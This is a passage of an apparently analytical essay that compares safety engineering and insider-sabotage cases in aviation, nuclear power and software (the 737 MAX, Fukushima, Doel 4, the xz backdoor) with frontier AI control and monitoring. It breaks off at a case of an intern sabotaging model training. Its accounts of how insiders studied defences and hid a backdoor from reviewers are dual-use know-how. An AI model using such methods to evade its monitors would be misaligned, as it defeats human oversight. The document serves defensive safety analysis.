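Planting backdoors in test models partly substitutes for experience that AI companies don't have yet. Airlines and nuclear plants have decades of it, and investigators have examined nearly every serious accident in detail. Both industries test and duplicate equipment under strict rules, but several of their worst accidents happened because protections failed together or because someone underestimated a hazard.

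### How aviation sets its targets

Aircraft designers start with the harm a failure could cause. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a limit for each degree of harm.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Most often it may happen, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 100,000 |
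| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* retraces the fairly rough calculation behind the last figure. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flying hours, and aircraft systems caused perhaps a tenth of them, or four per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted fewer than one per 10 million hours. They assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could each kill people, and allowed each failure a hundredth of that rate.

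An AI developer can't repeat this calculation, because it has neither the accident rate nor a count of the ways its model could cause a disaster. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that AI companies didn't appear to have set any limit on how likely or severe a harm they would accept. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. The paper argues that AI companies should experiment with such limits, but shouldn't let them determine their decisions while risk estimates are so unreliable.

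Another FAA rule, which may matter more than the number, forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic. Designers must assume that any one part will fail, however unlikely that is. Multiple failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so two pumps on one fuse count as one pump. An AI company that followed this rule would have to count its filter and its monitor as one layer until it had evidence that they fail independently.

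The FAA also says that a calculated probability alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently unlikely. Its analysis of outside events excludes sabotage, so the one-in-a-billion target doesn't account for deliberate damage by an insider.

### Checking the software

Butler and Finelli calculated that nobody can show by testing that software fails less than once in a billion hours. The FAA accepts that exhaustive tests of a complex system may be impossible, and lets manufacturers rely instead on "development assurance", planned work to find mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The usual standard for software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sets five levels according to the worst failure the software could cause.

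| Level | Worst failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Independent checking means that someone other than the author verifies the work. The tests also become more demanding at higher levels. Suppose a program should lower the nose if the nose is too high *and* the flaps are up. At level C, the tests must run every line of the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests would be enough for this, one with both conditions true, one with only the nose too high, and one with only the flaps up.

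A language model has no obvious equivalent. In some models, one prompt may use nearly all the weights, yet a reviewer learns little from it about how the model will answer the next prompt. The reviewer also cannot trace a requirement such as "refuse to help with bioweapons" to particular weights, the way he could trace one to lines of code.

DO-178C also offers limited protection against a bad requirement. If the specification requires a program to rely on a faulty sensor, a careful reviewer may confirm that it does. Someone has to notice the hazard earlier, when deciding what the software should do and how much harm it could cause.

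The manufacturer presents all this work to the FAA, which must certify the design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do some of the certification work on its behalf.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX passed through this system, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two flights.

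The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose back down. Each aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on any flight, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

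On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew eventually lost control of the aircraft. On the Ethiopian flight, the two sensors differed by 59 degrees. Comparing the sensors would have shown that one was wrong, though not which one. MCAS could then have switched itself off, as the redesigned version does.

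Boeing's safety assessment had underestimated this danger, rating an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", one of the milder classes. The FAA's present scale allows major failures to happen 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones, and the ban on single failures doesn't apply to major failures.

The rating depended partly on tests with pilots in a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing made the simulated stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but didn't simulate the faulty sensor. In the real aircraft, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and quickly follow a standard procedure.

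Crews met this fault on three flights and responded differently each time. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, in the same aircraft, the captain cut the electric power to the stabiliser and the crew landed safely. They reported several of the warnings to an engineer, but the aircraft flew again and crashed. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they test only whether staff can respond to one clear alarm from a monitor, when a real incident might set off ten confusing ones.

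Boeing had several chances to notice the danger:

- In 2012 a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee says Boeing never told the FAA.
- In December 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.
- In March 2016 Boeing let MCAS operate at lower speeds and raised the furthest it could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator, but the rating stayed the same.
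- In June 2016 an employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately.

The engineer who wrote in 2015 was one of the employees authorised to act for the FAA. Another of these employees had approved a 2013 plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing employees feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing says that it told the FAA about the expanded MCAS many times, and that FAA staff saw it working in flight tests.

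Sources disagree on whether the design broke the rules. The committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) says using one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. The FAA's draft review after the first crash found no "noncompliances". I think much of the disagreement stems from how the failure was rated, because a single sensor could be acceptable for a major failure but never for a catastrophic one. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault.

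The FAA's (2021) review of the Boeing 737 MAX's return to service lists reliance on one sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second. Boeing said the redesign had received over 375,000 hours of engineering and testing and 1,300 test flights, according to Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for 'Horrific Culmination' of Failures* (2020). By the rule of three, even 1,300 flights without a failure would only show that the aircraft fails less than about once in 430 flights, so most of the assurance has to come from understanding the fault and removing it.

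The FAA now tells manufacturers to consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all. It still says that calculating the probability of a crew error is not feasible.

### How nuclear plants test and duplicate

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, at about 6% of full power at first. Without cooling, the fuel can melt. The single-failure criterion requires cooling to continue even if any one component fails, so a plant that needs one cooling pump has at least two, each with its own power supply. Some German plants had four pumps and needed only two, so one could fail while another was under repair.

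Operators regularly test standby equipment to find hidden failures. American nuclear plants typically start each emergency diesel generator once a month. If a generator develops a hidden fault once in ten years, monthly testing means the fault goes unnoticed for half a month on average, so the generator is unavailable about 0.4% of the time. With yearly tests, the generator would be unavailable 5% of the time.

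Nuclear engineers also try to stop one event from disabling all the duplicate equipment. They put the duplicates in different rooms, behind fire barriers, and vary how they work. A pump driven by steam can back up an electric one, and boron, which absorbs neutrons, can shut down a reactor if the control rods jam. The US regulator's definition of defence in depth, which Ee and colleagues quote, covers people as well as machines, since it also includes access controls and emergency response.

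Probabilistic risk assessment adds these protections up. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, work out which combinations of failures would let each one damage the fuel, and multiply the probabilities. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years. Both of its generators fail on 1 in 1,000 such occasions, and on one in five of those the staff can't restore power before the batteries run out. The chance of damage from this sequence is

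0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 years. The middle number is the hardest to get right, because it depends on how often the generators fail together.

Norman Rasmussen led the first large study of this kind for the US regulator, published in 1975. It drew attention to small leaks and operator errors when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. Four years later, a small leak and operator errors led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The method can therefore reveal weak points even when its estimates of total risk are doubtful, but only if the analysts have thought of the event that starts the accident.

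### A candle and a wave

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were looking for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. They tested the seals by holding a lit candle beside them and watching the flame. The candle set fire to the foam in one seal. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables.

One reactor lost its emergency core cooling systems because cables for systems that should have backed each other up ran close together. Its operators kept the fuel under water with other pumps, including one that normally served the control rods. In 1980 the US regulator set rules for separating duplicate cables. A plant could, for example, put a three-hour fire barrier between them, or keep them 20 feet apart with nothing flammable in between and install fire detectors and automatic sprinklers.

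Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and generators started as they should. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site, after which 12 of the 13 could not supply power. If each generator had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of losing 12 or more would be about 1 in 10^23.

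Three of the generators used air for cooling and didn't need the pumps on the shore. The flood didn't damage these generators, but it ruined the switchgear that connected two of them to the plant. The third kept the fuel cool in reactors 5 and 6, while fuel melted in reactors 1, 2 and 3. Varying the generators had helped up to a point, but most of them still depended on equipment in places that flooded together. An AI company's monitors could also share an ordinary weakness, such as a single login service or a database that stores all the logs.

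The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres, far above what the plant's defences could handle, but it hadn't strengthened them. A parliamentary inquiry in 2012 called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the company. The House Committee blamed the 737 MAX crashes partly on the FAA being too close to Boeing. A regulator that shares the company's assumptions adds much less protection than an independent one because it is likely to miss the same problems, just as two similar filters do.

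These accidents also give a rough check on the calculations. By 2011 the world's nuclear power plants had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had destroyed or badly damaged five reactors. That is about one in 2,800 reactor-years, while Rasmussen's study had estimated one core melt in 20,000. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because Rasmussen studied two American designs, Chernobyl's was very different, and the three reactors at Fukushima failed for the same reason. Counting Fukushima once lowers the rate to one in 4,700, which shows how much a single accident can change the record even after half a century.

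### Are such accidents inevitable?

Sociologists and political scientists disagree about what this record means. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will occasionally have serious accidents however well people run them. He meant technologies whose parts interact in ways nobody fully anticipates and that are "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

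Three Mile Island was Perrow's main example. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light had gone out, which seemed to mean the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument appeared to show too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was fairly ordinary, but together they were baffling. Perrow thought more safety devices could make matters worse by adding interactions.

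He also saw a conflict in how to manage such systems. Surprises call for people on the spot who can use their own judgement, while tight coupling calls for drilled responses and central control. He doubted that an organisation could do both.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied air traffic control, a Californian nuclear plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, all of which did dangerous work with remarkably few disasters. On a carrier, orders normally come down through the ranks, but in an emergency the person who knows most can take charge, regardless of rank. Karl Weick, a psychologist, and his co-authors describe a seaman who reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere until someone found the tool. The next day the seaman received a formal commendation.

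Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described habits that such organisations share. Staff pay close attention to small failures and distrust simple explanations. They watch what is happening instead of relying on the plan, practise recovering from trouble, and defer to expertise over rank. Boeing in 2016 seems to fit this description poorly, since its engineers asked the right questions about the sensor but those questions led to no changes.

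Sagan, who later warned about adding guards, tested the two theories against the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the arsenal to support the optimists, because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Instead he found a series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at what he took for an intruder climbing the fence, but was actually a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

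Both sides can cite the bear incident as evidence. For Sagan, it shows how an extra alarm can create a danger that nobody designed. For La Porte and his colleagues, it could equally show an organisation catching its own mistake in time. La Porte also objected that his group had described how some organisations behaved and had never promised that accidents wouldn't happen.

This disagreement is hard to settle with evidence. Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen eventually, so a decade without one doesn't refute it. He also didn't count every disaster as support for the theory, and attributed Chernobyl and Challenger to more ordinary management failures. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records and didn't compare them with similar ones that had failed. A good record may also be too short to rule out a substantial risk. By the rule of three, 40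 years without a meltdown at one plant shows only that its risk is below about 1 in 13 per year.

Hospitals might offer a better test, because they harm patients often enough for the rate to be measured. One hospital programme adopted high-reliability methods and reported that its rate of serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. The result is encouraging, but the hospital's own staff decided which events to include, and a stricter definition or better reporting could have changed it.

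Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 software experiment with Knight, and several colleagues later criticised both schools. They argued that safety and reliability are different, since a part can work exactly as designed and still cause an accident. MCAS, for example, responded to a sensor reading as its designers had specified. I find this distinction the most useful point for AI, because a model can reliably pursue a goal that its developers specified badly.

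Both theories recommend simpler connections between systems and more time to respond, so the choice between them matters less to an AI company than it seems. High-reliability habits may transfer poorly to AI research, because carrier crews repeat similar tasks every day and soon learn of their mistakes, while AI researchers are often building something new and may not learn of theirs for months.

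### How frontier AI compares

AI developers lack most of the conditions that let these industries learn. New laws, including a 2025 California law on frontier AI, have started to require incident reports, but no American or European regulator has to approve a model before release in the way the FAA has to approve an aircraft.

AI is easier to fix than aircraft in one respect, because a company can withdraw a model within minutes if it runs on the company's own computers. The 737 MAX fleet, by contrast, kept flying for more than four months after the first crash. But a company can't recall model weights once it has published them.

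| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Detailed requirements for each system, which can still be wrong, as with MCAS | Detailed, with a list of accidents the plant must withstand | Published rules for behaviour; Byrnes doubts that a full specification is possible for advanced AI |
| Failure data | Decades of flights and accident investigations | Decades of records on parts, but few major accidents | No comparable statistics, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* |
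| Rate of design change | Slow: the MAX updated a design first certified in 1967 | Very slow: plants run for decades | Fast: new models within months, and updates in between |
| Independent regulator | Certifies each design, but delegates some of the work to the manufacturer | Licenses and inspects each plant | No approval before release in the US or EU; the EU's AI Office supervises the largest models |
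| Incident reporting | Compulsory for accidents, with a confidential scheme for near misses | Compulsory, with international sharing of data on common-cause failures | New legal duties in the EU and California; much still depends on what companies choose to publish |
| Tolerance of delay | High after a disaster: the US grounded the MAX for 20 months; lower during development | High: Japan ran no reactors for almost two years after September 2013 | Probably low: rivals may not wait, and Dung and Mai expect companies to reject safeguards that make models less capable |

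## The record of insider sabotage in other fields

Unlike the fire at Browns Ferry, some damage at nuclear plants is deliberate. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a study for the US nuclear regulator that counted 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and building sites between 1974 and 1980 and attributed most of them to insiders. In 2012, someone apparently put engine coolant into the oil of a backup diesel generator at the San Onofre plant in California, which would have made the generator fail when the plant needed it.

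Four cases, two of them from outside nuclear power, show how insiders get past controls.

### Koeberg, 1982

Rodney Wilkinson, a former South African fencing champion, opposed nuclear power and had deserted from the army in Angola, wrecking an armoured truck. *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (van Wyk, 2015) reports that a contractor building the Koeberg nuclear plant near Cape Town hired him as a draughtsman without any background check. After 18 months he stole a set of building plans. He and his girlfriend, Heather Gray, took them to the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement fighting apartheid. The ANC feared a government trap, so it vetted him before asking him to attack the plant himself. He then went back to his job at Koeberg.

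About 5,000 people worked on the site, most of them in a reactor building that wasn't yet a controlled area. The plant had tightened security that year after intruders twice got in, but Wilkinson came through the gate as an employee. He smuggled in four mines, carrying them first in a secret compartment in his Renault and then in his overalls (Daily Maverick, 2020). He put them on the two reactor heads and among cables below the control rooms, set 24-hour fuses and left as usual.

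The mines exploded on 18 and 19 December 1982. Wilkinson told Daily Maverick that the attack was a political statement and had to happen safely before start-up. The attack still cost almost 500 million rand and delayed the plant by 18 months. The government called an urgent cabinet meeting and stepped up its raids on neighbouring countries, but van Wyk records no change in how the plant vetted its workers. The public learned Wilkinson's name 13 years later, when he and Gray told their story to the journalist Beresford (1995). South Africa's truth commission granted them amnesty in 1999.

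### Doel 4, 2014

On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium opened a valve meant for draining the turbine's lubricating oil into an emergency tank during a fire. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster, reports that the saboteur had also turned the sign on the valve so that it still read "closed". The plant shut down automatically, but the turbine seized before it could stop. The reactor was unharmed. An early estimate put repairs at €30 million, and BRF puts the total, including lost output, at almost €140 million.

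Investigators concluded that the culprit was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. They couldn't narrow down the suspects much further because no camera covered the valve and the badge system didn't restrict each worker to the areas his job required.

The plant has since added a rule that at least two people must be present in strategic areas. *Doel 4*, a statement by the plant's operator, Electrabel, also lists more cameras, extra locks and stricter access controls.

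Prosecutors published a composite portrait of a suspect in 2019, but the investigation ended after seven years without charges. BRF dates the closing of the file to 2022 and described the case as still unsolved ten years after the sabotage. Alex Polfliet, who wrote a book about the case, points out that two of the plant's workers had left to join Islamic State in 2012 and that the plant dismissed others over security concerns after the sabotage. BRF notes that this proves nothing and that nobody ever claimed responsibility.

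### The anthrax letters, 2001

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people and sickening 17 others. The official investigation concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone (Department of Justice, *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*). Investigators had traced the spores to a single batch that Ivins created and maintained (Harvard National Security Journal, *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation*, 2010).

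Ivins took his own life in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A 2011 National Academy of Sciences review found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The FBI's conclusion therefore also depends on other evidence, such as a chart of Ivins's night hours in the laboratory, included in the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Documents*.

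If the FBI is right, Ivins was able to grow anthrax spores, dry them and carry them out without a colleague watching. The laboratory also failed to act on his long history of psychiatric problems, which it could have known about. An expert panel concluded in 2011 that these problems should have kept him away from anthrax. New federal rules in 2012 required laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep assessing it afterwards.

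### The xz backdoor, 2024

XZ Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files, included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it and decided which changes went in. In late 2021 someone calling himself Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and could soon publish new versions himself.

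In February 2024 he published a release with a backdoor. Its code was in files that looked like damaged samples for testing the compression. The script that unpacked it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, where other programmers would normally look. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loaded the altered library, so anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run commands on those machines.

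Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed that logins took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used kinds of Linux, but not their stable releases.

Collin removed Jia Tan's access and the malicious code. Arch Linux, which had also shipped the altered package, switched to building xz from the public repository. Jia Tan, whom nobody has publicly identified, seems to have been an outsider who deliberately became an insider over two years.

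### Checking people

A background check looks for problems such as a criminal record, debts and false claims about past jobs. It would probably have stopped Wilkinson, given his desertion. But it can't predict what someone will do ten years later. Leonid Smirnov, for example, had worked for many years at a Russian nuclear facility before he stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from it in 1992.

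Personnel reliability programmes therefore continue the checks after hiring. In the US military's version, which covers people who handle nuclear weapons, a candidate first goes through a background investigation, a medical review and an interview. A certifying official then decides whether to trust the candidate with the job. From then on, supervisors and colleagues must report worrying changes, such as heavy drinking or money trouble, and the person must report his own medical treatment. The official can suspend someone for a few days while he takes a strong painkiller, or remove him permanently, without having to prove that he did anything wrong.

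These programmes work only if people report what they see. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned them to look out if a holy war came. He was later arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. The plants' rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported him.

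### Limiting what one person can do

Other controls don't depend on judging anyone's character. Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall (2005), in *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, list two of them together. One is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires and removing it when the job changes. At Doel, badges that opened only the necessary doors would have kept some people away from the valve and shortened the list of suspects.

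Separation of duties divides a task so that no one can finish it alone. A clerk who enters a payment can't also approve it. Similarly, a programmer who writes a change can't also release it, whereas Jia Tan could do both.

A two-person rule goes further by requiring both people to be present at the same time. In American nuclear weapons work, the rule applies in marked areas called no-lone zones. Both people must have passed the reliability programme, know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step, and stay where each can see what the other is doing.

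Land-based missiles also have physical barriers to launch. Two officers in an underground control centre each have a lock on the safe that holds the launch keys and codes. They check the order against the codes separately, then must turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A second pair in another control centre normally has to do the same before anything launches.

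Even so, two people can conspire or give in to threats. Opening the vault at the Northern Bank in Belfast took two managers. In 2004, robbers took the managers' families hostage and stole £26 million. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about a tenth of insider crimes involved a conspiracy. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

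Assigning partners at random helps against conspiracies. If 20 people are qualified for a job and two of them are conspiring, the chance that random assignment pairs those two is 1 in 19. If they can choose their own partners, requiring people to work in pairs offers no protection against them.

### Counting material and checking software

Nuclear plants also try to notice if material disappears. Accountants take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with a physical count:

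missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the month with 100 kg of uranium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg should have 105 kg left. If the count finds 104.8 kg, the missing 0.2 kg may be measurement error or material stuck to pipes. If the plant investigates only losses above 0.5 kg, a thief who takes 0.1 kg a month will usually escape notice and have 1.2 kg after a year. Over several months, Smirnov took small amounts that passed as ordinary production losses. Adding up the monthly differences makes this kind of theft easier to detect, because measurement errors tend to cancel out.

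The method works poorly for anthrax. Because bacteria multiply, a thief can steal a sample too small for anyone to notice the loss, then grow more elsewhere. The method also does little against sabotage that doesn't involve taking anything, such as opening a valve.

Software has two similar checks. One is mandatory review, in which a colleague has to approve each change. This would have made the xz attack harder, but to catch it, a reviewer would have had to question a compressed test file that was supposed to look like nonsense. If the only other reviewer is an exhausted volunteer, they may approve changes quickly.

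The other check covers the step from readable source code to the program that computers run. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Two organisations can build the program separately and compare the results. If one has tampered with its copy, the files won't match.

Reproducible builds alone wouldn't have caught the xz backdoor, because everyone who built the program from the poisoned package would have got the same poisoned result. Comparing the package with the public repository could have exposed the extra script, but someone would still have had to examine the differences, since many packages legitimately contain generated files that the repository lacks. An AI company that checks a model's weights by retraining it from the recorded data and code would have the same problem. Data poisoned before anyone recorded it would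 poison the retrained model too.

### Bunn and Sagan's lessons

Bunn and Sagan drew their ten lessons from nuclear sites, armies, banks, intelligence agencies and other organisations. Their examples included Koeberg and the anthrax letters, so only Doel and xz are new tests of the lessons.

| Lesson | One of their examples | The four cases |
|---|---|---|
| Don't assume it can't happen in your organisation | Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984 | Supported: Ivins was a senior scientist and Jia Tan a trusted maintainer |
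| Don't rely on background checks | Smirnov, trusted for years | Weak test: Koeberg and xz had no checks to fail |
| Don't assume that people will act on warning signs | Nidal Hasan got good reports for years before killing 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009 | Supported by Ivins, and perhaps by Doel, where someone had interfered with pumps |
| Don't rule out conspiracies | The Northern Bank robbery | Unclear: no case has two proven insiders |
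| Don't rely on one protection | Researchers defeated all 120 types of security seal they tested | Supported: xz depended on trust in its maintainers |
| Don't ignore culture and grievances | A Russian institute switched off a radiation detector every Thursday | Weak: Wilkinson's motive was political, and Doel's is unknown |
| Expect insiders to know the defences | Robert Hanssen searched FBI files for his own name while spying for Russia | Strongly supported, especially by Doel and xz |
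| Don't assume that people follow the rules | Guards learned the details of mock attacks up to three weeks ahead | Little evidence: the main problem was missing rules |
| Watch for harm without malice | Ivins | Disputed |
| Prepare to limit the damage | Japanese officials avoided realistic nuclear accident drills before Fukushima | Supported: early discovery kept xz out of stable releases |

The seventh lesson, that insiders can learn the defenses and work around them, holds up best. Jia Tan put the script where reviewers were unlikely to look, and the Doel saboteur turned the sign on the valve. The model of a bank guarding valuables behind fixed defenses doesn't describe these attacks very well, because the attackers had time to study the defenses from inside.

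The ninth lesson is harder to accept. Bunn and Sagan think that Ivins wanted to revive interest in his anthrax work and may not have meant to kill anyone, since he could have killed far more people. This is a guess, as Ivins died without being tried, and the fact that he posted anthrax makes it hard to believe he wanted to avoid hurting people. Wilkinson fits the lesson better. He meant to damage the plant but tried to avoid spreading radiation, so a check for people who wanted to cause a nuclear disaster might have missed him.

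Their advice about grievances has more support elsewhere. In a study of computer sabotage at important American facilities, 92% of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. Fair treatment and a working complaints process cost little compared with guards, but they wouldn't have stopped Wilkinson and probably wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan.

### One saboteur among 5,000

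The same study of computer sabotage found that 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. But the study looked only at saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many harmless people also worry their colleagues. Without that number, companies can't know how well such worries distinguish saboteurs from harmless people.

Suppose a site has 5,000 staff, as Koeberg did, and one of them is a saboteur. A screen always flags the saboteur but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

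4,999 × 0.01 ≈ 50

The screen flags 51 people, 50 of whom are innocent, so a flagged person has about a 2% chance of being the saboteur. If the screen catches only half of saboteurs, the chance falls to about 1%. Most sites presumably have no saboteur, and at those sites every flag is false.

Cutting the rate of false flags to 0.1% leaves five innocent people flagged, which a small security team could handle. But a stricter threshold usually misses more of the guilty. The National Academies' 2003 review of the polygraph, or lie detector, uses an example of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, while one set to flag only about 40 people in total would miss eight spies. Both results assume a more accurate test than the review describes as likely. Aldrich Ames passed his polygraphs while spying for Moscow inside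 the CIA.

A second screen can help if it measures something different. If it also wrongly flags 1% of people and its mistakes are independent of the first screen's, only about one innocent person in 10,000 will fail both, or an average of 0.5 people at this site. But the two screens may make the same mistakes, as redundant safeguards often do. For example, someone going through a divorce might look nervous in an interview and also start working odd hours.

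Monitoring can also fail because false alarms can make people stop responding. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee and began hammering on a building full of bomb-grade uranium. They had set off several alarms, but the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras used to check alarms had been broken for months.

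Screening can still be worthwhile when a flag has only a 1 in 51 chance of being right, if the flag leads to a quiet conversation or a second look at someone's access. Dismissing everyone flagged would be unfair and would leave 50 innocent former employees with a grievance. It is less certain how well whole programmes work. The US government's biosecurity advisory board found little evidence in 2009 that reliability measures could identify dangerous insiders, and *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research, still describes significant gaps in knowledge.

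### What it costs the staff

The FBI's search for the anthrax killer shows how a false positive can harm an innocent person. For years it investigated another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the Attorney General publicly called a "person of interest". Reporters followed him, and he lost his job. The government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million in 2008. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes how investigators eliminated him as a suspect.

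Most harms are smaller and harder to see. Employers with reliability programmes ask staff about their drinking, debts, medicines and state of mind. An employee who might lose his post for seeing a psychiatrist has a reason not to see one, so the programme can hide the problems it is meant to find and leave them untreated. Employees may also avoid reporting a friend if a report could end the friend's career. Staff are more likely to report worries early if the usual result is help or a temporary change of duties.

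Controls on the work itself, such as the two-person rule, intrude less on private life. They apply to everyone, so they don't single anyone out as a suspect. But they take extra time and wages, and people tend to get round rules they find pointless. Bunn and Sagan recommend regularly removing rules that add little security.

### The cases nobody knows about

Case histories can't show how common insider sabotage is, because other attacks may still look like ordinary faults. The Doel saboteur wrecked a turbine, which nobody could overlook. If he had slightly damaged a bearing, engineers might have blamed wear. Freund found the xz backdoor because it caused a delay that a better programmer might have avoided.

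The record also leaves out sabotage that controls deterred. A worker who gives up a plan because the two-person rule keeps him from entering a room alone leaves no record, so the rule's success isn't counted. A collection of successful attacks therefore makes controls look less effective than they are, while the absence of undetected attacks makes them look more effective, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

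Records of even the known cases are incomplete. Nuclear operators routinely share reports of accidents, but Bunn and Sagan found no comparable sharing of reports on security incidents. Nobody can interview the Doel saboteur or Jia Tan about what nearly stopped them. Wilkinson gave interviews, but he warned in South African History Online's *Rodney Wilkinson* that he might be remembering the story as people tell it instead of what happened.

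Deliberate tests avoid some of these gaps because the testers know how many attempts they made. A security expert told Bunn that a company gave him a sample it was confident its radiation detector would catch. He carried it through undetected three times out of five. Testing a whole organisation this way is harder because, as Bunn and Sagan note, a fully realistic exercise could endanger people.

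## Cases of insiders misusing access at AI companies

AI companies have a much shorter public record of insider misuse than nuclear plants or armies. A jury has convicted a former Google engineer of theft, and an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room is awaiting trial. Accounts of the other well-known cases, at ByteDance and xAI, come mostly from the companies' statements about their own staff.

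### Sabotage at ByteDance

In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had disrupted training on more than 8,000 chips and caused over $10 million of damage. ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project, and said it had dismissed him in August. But it called the rumoured damage greatly exaggerated and said the interference hadn't affected its commercial products or its main large models.

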